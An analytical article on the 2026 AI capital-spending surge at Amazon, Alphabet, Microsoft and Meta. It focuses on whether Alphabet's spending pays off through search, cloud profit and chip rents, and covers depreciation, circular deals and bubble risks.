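Subscriptions and ads bring in money month by month, but a company has to pay up front for most of the computers that run its AI products. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026. Their total for the year will be nearly three times that of 2024, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026).

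| Capital expenditure | Third quarter of 2026 | Change from a year earlier | Plan for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | +118% | about $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | +114% | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | over $45 billion (remainder) | | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | +80% | $135–145 billion |
| All four | over $210 billion | +84% | $720–740 billion |

Not all of this capital expenditure is for AI. Amazon's total includes warehouses as well as $51.1 billion for its cloud business, AWS. But capital expenditure also leaves out many data centres that the companies will rent. Meta has a 20% share in projects in Louisiana and Texas that will cost about $41 billion to build, and it will start paying rent on them in 2028 and 2029.

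The four companies' combined trailing twelve-month free cash flow fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year. In the third quarter, free cash flow was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, and Meta had turned to a large share sale. All four companies still report large profits because depreciation spreads the cost of the equipment over later years. Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend a combined $1 trillion in 2027.

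### Alphabet's cash and commitments

Alphabet's operations produced $42.3 billion of cash in the third quarter, 13% less than a year earlier, and it spent $51.4 billion on capital expenditure. That left free cash flow of −$9.1 billion, compared with −$5.9 billion in the second quarter.

Most of the third-quarter shortfall came from two unusual payments: the $5.2 billion Android fine and $3.2 billion for inventory, which Alphabet's managers linked to the TPU systems it has begun to sell. Without those payments, free cash flow would have been about −$0.6 billion. But Alphabet has to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter to meet its plan, so the gap is unlikely to close soon. Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, reports expected total spending of $300 billion for 2027.

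Alphabet is raising the money from investors. Rijo reports that the company sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of shares in the third quarter and bought back no stock. In June, it announced an $84.8 billion share sale, including $10 billion to Berkshire Hathaway.

Alphabet has also promised to spend far more than it has spent so far. Its quarterly filing lists $924.4 billion of purchase commitments, some of which run past 2031. These commitments are more than four and a half times its planned capital expenditure for 2026, although they also cover expenses such as electricity and video rights. Rijo reports another $130.5 billion of leases on data centres and energy that had not yet started. If AI revenue disappointed, Alphabet could cancel projects it had not signed for, but it would still owe much of this money.

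### A yearly cost for $200 billion of assets

Comparing a year's purchases with a year's revenue requires converting the purchases into a yearly cost. That cost includes depreciation and the cost of capital, which is the return investors could earn by putting the same money elsewhere at similar risk. Company accounts show the interest on debt but not the return shareholders expect, so an investment can add to reported profit and still be a poor use of money.

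first-year cost = servers ÷ server life + buildings ÷ building life + cost of capital × total

Suppose Alphabet spends $200 billion, two-thirds of it on servers and one-third on buildings. This is close to the actual split in the third quarter, when about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment. Alphabet depreciates that equipment over six years and data centres over seven to 40 years. The table uses 25 years for the buildings and a 10% cost of capital.

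| First-year cost of $200 billion of assets | Servers last six years | Servers last four years |
|---|---|---|
| Depreciation on $133 billion of servers | $22.2 billion | $33.3 billion |
| Depreciation on $67 billion of buildings | $2.7 billion | $2.7 billion |
| Cost of capital | $20.0 billion | $20.0 billion |
| Total | $44.9 billion | $56.0 billion |

Shortening the servers' life by two years adds $11 billion a year. Lowering the cost of capital from 10% to 7% has about as large an effect, reducing the total with six-year servers to $39 billion.

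The yearly cost is highest in the first year and falls as the assets age, because less money remains tied up in them. With equal yearly payments, like those on a mortgage, the cost while the servers last would be about $38 billion a year if they last six years and $49 billion if they last four. None of these figures includes electricity, repairs or staff.

The calculation also covers only one year's purchases. If Alphabet spends $300 billion in 2027, split in the same proportions, those assets will cost about $67 billion in their first year, while the 2026 assets will cost $42 billion in their second. The total for that year would be about $110 billion, excluding assets Alphabet bought before 2026.

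### Search revenue and cloud profit

Google Search & other brought in $6.8 billion more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, an annualized gain of $27 billion. Google Cloud, which rents out computing power and sells AI models and business software, raised its quarterly operating profit from $3.59 billion to $11.12 billion, according to Xinhua. That is an annualized gain of $30 billion.

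The $57 billion of growth combines search revenue with cloud profit, so comparing it with the $45 billion cost doesn't show whether the growth covers the cost. Google has to use the search revenue to pay phone makers, browsers, engineers and electricity bills, as well as part of the cost of the new machines. Alphabet has already subtracted depreciation on the machines that Cloud uses from the cloud profit, so subtracting the full $45 billion would count some of that depreciation twice.

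Operating profit is a better basis for comparing the two businesses. In Google Services, the segment that includes search, quarterly operating profit excluding fines rose by between $2.1 billion and $3.1 billion, depending on whether the segment bore the 2026 charge. Annualized, that is $9 billion to $13 billion, including contributions from YouTube and subscriptions. Cloud operating profit grew by at least twice as much.

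Costs outside the two segments, which include developing frontier models, grew by about $15 billion a year over the same period. A test of the whole company includes these costs. Alphabet's operating profit before depreciation, excluding the fines, rose from $40.3 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $49.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annualized increase of about $38 billion. Its capital expenditure in the four quarters to September 2026 was $160 billion, which has a first-year cost of about $36 billion on the assumptions above.

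Alphabet's profit before depreciation grew by $38 billion, roughly matching the $36 billion cost of the investment. That is a better result than the negative cash flow suggests, especially since some of the new equipment was not yet in use. But this assumes that AI produced all of Alphabet's growth. If profit before depreciation would have risen by 10% anyway, $16 billion of the increase was unrelated to the new spending, and the remaining $22 billion is well below the cost of the investment.

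### Growth that would have come anyway

Search revenue was already growing before AI answers. It rose by about 9% a year in the three years to June 2025, and Google did not introduce AI Overviews in the United States until the last 14 months of that period. Inflation, economic growth and the shift to online shopping all bring money into search advertising.

How much of the $27 billion came from AI therefore depends on what search revenue would have done without it.

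| Search revenue growth without AI | Yearly revenue added by AI |
|---|---|
| +9% | $7 billion |
| +5% | $16 billion |
| No growth | $27 billion |
| −10% | $50 billion |

Google's accounts are consistent with both the top row, which its critics might choose, and the bottom row, which its managers might prefer. The top row assumes that, without AI, Google would have lost no more searches to chatbots than it actually did, which seems to understate the investment's value. The bottom row assumes a large shift to rivals within a year.

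Some of the revenue that AI added also has little to do with AI answers. Google, much like Meta, uses AI to help advertisers write ads and to match those ads to searches. Those systems could have raised revenue on the old results page, and they would have needed far fewer machines than a new product that writes long answers.

### Splitting the cost of shared machines

Nobody outside Alphabet could calculate the return on AI search, even with a reliable revenue figure, because the same machines also run the Gemini app, serve cloud customers and train models. Alphabet also does not charge its central research on frontier models to the segment that includes search.

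More disclosure would help, but there would still be no single correct way to divide the cost of shared servers. Suppose a server costs $12,000 a year, answers searches during the day and trains models at night. Dividing the cost by hours assigns $6,000 to each job. If Google bought the server to handle the daytime peak, search should arguably bear the full $12,000, since training only uses the server when it would otherwise be idle. If Google would have bought it for training anyway, search should bear almost nothing. The return on AI search could look excellent or terrible depending on which method Google chose.

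The computing needed for the answers themselves is easier to estimate. Under the earlier assumptions, a year of AI Overviews costs about $2 billion, or $11 billion at Claude Sonnet 5.5's list price. AI Mode's longer answers would add to this, perhaps by a lot. But the first-year cost of Alphabet's 2026 purchases alone is $45 billion, so summaries of search results can't be the main reason for buying so much equipment.

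The revenue from AI answers therefore has to cover only the machines that AI Overviews and AI Mode use. If it does, they can be good products even though they could never pay for all of Alphabet's data centres. Alphabet has to justify the rest of its data centre spending in other ways.

### Spending as insurance

Sundar Pichai described the spending as "a long-range planning process, not a short-term allocation exercise", according to TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10%* (2026). One long-term reason to spend is to protect Google's existing profits. If people took their questions to ChatGPT, Google would lose search revenue whether or not its own AI answers earned anything. On this view, new revenue is the wrong measure of the investment, which pays off if it prevents a large enough loss.

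To estimate that loss, suppose Google keeps 85 cents of each dollar of search revenue after paying partners and can't cut its other costs when revenue falls. Search revenue is running at about $253 billion a year.

| Yearly cost to cover | Fall in search revenue it must prevent |
|---|---|
| $11 billion (AI Overviews at list price) | 5% |
| $45 billion (all 2026 purchases) | 21% |
| $110 billion (2026 and 2027 purchases) | 51% |

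The insurance argument is convincing for the AI answers themselves. With a billion people using ChatGPT every week, a search engine without AI answers could easily lose 5% of its revenue. A fall of 21% is also possible, since Baidu's advertising revenue fell 22% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. But for 2027 the argument holds only if Google would otherwise lose half of its search revenue, which is hard to believe when search was still growing 12% even with AI Mode holding it back.

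Spending on AI differs from buying insurance because it doesn't compensate a company for its losses. Baidu paid for AI answers and still lost advertising revenue. Google's spending is worthwhile only to the extent that it changes what users do, and its rivals are spending too. If Google and OpenAI each double their computing power to keep up with each other, both will have spent more without gaining any users.

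The argument might still apply to more than the cost of the answers if Google needs a frontier model to keep its users. Whether it does depends on what people come to expect from a free assistant. A small model can summarise a few web pages well enough, but it can't compete with ChatGPT at planning a holiday or comparing insurance policies over twenty steps.

Microsoft's experience is a reason to be cautious about assuming that AI products threaten Google's search revenue. Bing had an AI chat feature before Google did, and its share of searches rose by about one percentage point. If a Google manager had argued in 2023 that the company would lose a fifth of its search revenue to Bing unless it spent whatever was needed, the manager would have been wrong, though the same argument about ChatGPT might have been right.

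### Cloud customers

The strongest case for the spending is that other companies are paying for much of it. Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled in a year to $30.7 billion in the third quarter, after growing 82% in the second, as Pichai reported. Its operating margin rose from about 24% to 36.2%. Luke Lango, an analyst quoted by Gerut, argued that Alphabet's difficulty was paying for the build-out, not a lack of customers.

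Cloud's extra profit of $30 billion a year more than covers the cost of capital on the entire $200 billion, which at 10% is $20 billion a year, even though Cloud uses only part of it. The profit is already net of depreciation on the machines Cloud uses, so the cost of capital is the main cost left to cover.

However, much of the depreciation is still to come. A full year's depreciation on $200 billion of assets is about $25 billion, but Alphabet's total depreciation in the third quarter was only $11 billion higher, at an annual rate, than a year earlier. Cloud's profit will have to keep growing just to absorb its share of the remaining depreciation.

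Customers have signed contracts for some of that growth. Alphabet's backlog, the revenue it has under contract but has not yet earned, was $567.7 billion, or more than four and a half years of Cloud revenue at the third-quarter pace. That is less than the $924.4 billion of purchase commitments, though those also serve search and YouTube. Contracts also produce revenue only if customers can pay. OpenAI, for example, expects to burn another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information, so any cloud company that serves it depends partly on investors continuing to fund OpenAI.

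Part of Cloud's growth also comes from selling hardware, which isn't a return on data centres. Google now sells complete TPU systems, which combine its chips with software, storage and networking. *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026) reports that these were "a meaningful contributor" to growth. Google earns the profit on a system when it sells it, while a machine it rents out can bring in money every month for years. It also counts the systems it sells as inventory, not capital expenditure. If these sales produced a quarter of the extra profit, about $23 billion a year would be left as a return on the data centres.

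Demand from cloud customers doesn't make AI answers profitable either, since it would exist even if Google had never put an AI Overview on a results page. An investor who expects AI Mode always to earn less than ordinary search could still consider Alphabet's spending sensible, because the company can rent the machines to others. Meta has much less of this protection. Fitzgerald notes that Meta's agent, Muse, is not yet profitable and that Meta is counting on making it more than ten times cheaper to run within a year.

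### Circular deals

Some of the customers' money comes from the companies that sell to them. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends it all on renting the cloud company's machines. The cloud company reports $10 billion of revenue and owns shares that it values at $10 billion, but no outside customer has paid anything. The deal can still be a good one if the developer uses the machines to build something people will buy, but until it does, the revenue shows only that the cloud company was willing to invest.

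Alphabet has several such arrangements. Its backlog includes $16.8 billion from Crux AI, a joint venture that Google partly owns. It also owns shares in Anthropic, which rents its chips. Google, in turn, rents Nvidia chips from SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, in which Alphabet owns shares. According to the newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026), rent from Google and Anthropic, worth billions of dollars a month, made it possible for SpaceX to go public in June. Google's rent therefore helped support the value of Alphabet's investment.

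The Crux contract is only 3% of the backlog, so it can't explain much of Cloud's growth. Anthropic matters more, but its customers pay it more than it spends on computing, so most of its money no longer needs to come from its investors. Not all of this demand is therefore circular. Alphabet doesn't publish how much of the backlog belongs to developers whose customers don't yet pay them enough to cover their bills.

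Alphabet has also guaranteed up to $98.5 billion of other companies' obligations, such as a tenant's rent on a data centre. A note to its 2025 accounts, *Commitments and Contingencies*, lists $5.7 billion of guarantees, but those covered only equipment for power projects, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Alphabet may never have to pay, and it might take over some of the assets if it did. But tenants would be most likely to default when demand for AI computing was weak, so Alphabet would have the least use for any data centres it took over.

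### Server lifetimes

The argument that companies understate their costs depends largely on how long servers last. If servers that Alphabet expects to last six years become useless after four, the true first-year cost of its 2026 purchases is $56 billion instead of $45 billion, and its reported profits are too high until it corrects the figure. Baidu's 2025 write-down was such a correction.

Nvidia responds that its older chips still bring in rental income, as Insider Monkey's *NVIDIA’s Older GPUs Still Earn Rent* describes. Late-2026 prices partly support this. The H200, a chip from 2024, was renting for $6.53 an hour, and even the cheaper offers of about $5 were far above the cost of its electricity.

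An owner will keep renting out a chip as long as the rent exceeds the cost of running it, even if the rent will never cover the purchase price. A six-year-old chip that earns 50 cents an hour and uses 20 cents of electricity is still worth running, but it may have been a bad investment. Rents during a shortage are also a poor guide to rents in a normal year, because people who can't get the newest chip will pay a lot to rent an old one.

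The timing of a server's income matters as well as the number of years it earns. Suppose a server earns $100 in its first year and 30% less in each year after that. Over six years it earns $294, almost three-quarters of it in the first three. Equal yearly depreciation charges only half of the server's cost in those three years, so the server looks more profitable at first than it is, and less profitable later. While a company buys more servers each year, many of its servers are new, so its profit is overstated.

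Alphabet may be less exposed than a company that only rents out Nvidia chips, because it can move older machines from training to simpler work, such as summarising search results. This helps only up to a point, because space and electricity have been in short supply and new chips could use them better than old ones.

### Falling chip rents and the bubble view

A harsher view is that the whole industry has built too much. Ken Griffin, founder of the investment firm Citadel, has warned that investors are probably in a bubble, as businesses struggle to get consistent value from AI. On this view, cloud profits reflect a boom among companies building AI, and those profits will fall when the companies run out of money or no longer need so many chips.

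If all four companies' assets had the same mix as Alphabet's, the $730 billion they plan to spend in 2026 would cost about $164 billion in the first year. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two largest independent AI developers, had combined revenue of about $118 billion a year at their autumn pace. This rough comparison overstates the shortfall because the four companies also use their machines for ads and ordinary cloud work, but it also understates it because the two developers spend much of their revenue on things other than computing.

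Chip rents are a more direct sign of whether there is too much capacity, and they began to fall in November 2026. A Chinese financial news service relayed a report from The Information that multi-year rents on some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had dropped by 30% to 40% within weeks (财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026)). Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against the US housing market before 2008, said that if the report was true, the fall had only begun.

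| Nvidia chip rents, late November 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| Multi-year contracts for some advanced chips | −30% to −40% within weeks |
| B200 and B300 leases of three to five years, one buyer | −20% from the October average |
| B300, market index | −24% from its recent peak |
| H200, market index | −16% from its recent peak |
| B200, market index | −9% from its recent peak |
| B200, compared with late August | +48% |

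The last row makes the fall less alarming. Rents on the B200 rose by roughly 60% between late August and early November, then lost only part of that gain. SpaceX cut its price for small groups of chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. The new price was about what Anthropic and Google already paid. Musk said that prices for the large clusters used to train models were still rising.

Some of the causes may also be temporary. A US rule that took effect in November restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres, which left more chips for American customers. Delays in building data centres reduced demand, because developers can't use the chips until the buildings are ready.

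Other causes look more lasting. Borrowing has become more expensive. JPMorgan expected shipments of new AI chips to rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus. Brokers quoted in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* think some start-ups rented more servers than they could use. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200 chips, although it may simply have wanted newer ones.

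A lasting fall in chip rental prices would reduce Google Cloud's profit substantially, because most of its $19.6 billion in third-quarter costs would stay the same. If prices fell by 30% on half of its revenue, quarterly profit would drop by $4.6 billion, from $11.1 billion to $6.5 billion. That would cancel about $18 billion of the $30 billion yearly gain. Long contracts would delay the effect, and more customers might rent chips at the lower price, but the argument from cloud profit is weaker if rents keep falling.

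Several weeks of falling prices after a steep rise do not establish that the industry has overbuilt. A year of falling prices would be strong evidence, especially if prices also fell for large clusters, where they were still rising in November, and Alphabet's backlog stopped growing.

Cheaper chips would have the opposite effect on AI answers. In the earlier example, a chip that rents for $3 an hour generates a million tokens for 42 cents. If the rent fell by 40%, the same tokens would cost 25 cents, and advertising could pay for longer answers. A newcomer that rents its chips would benefit immediately. Google would still be paying for machines bought at the old price, while competing with rivals whose answers cost less to produce.
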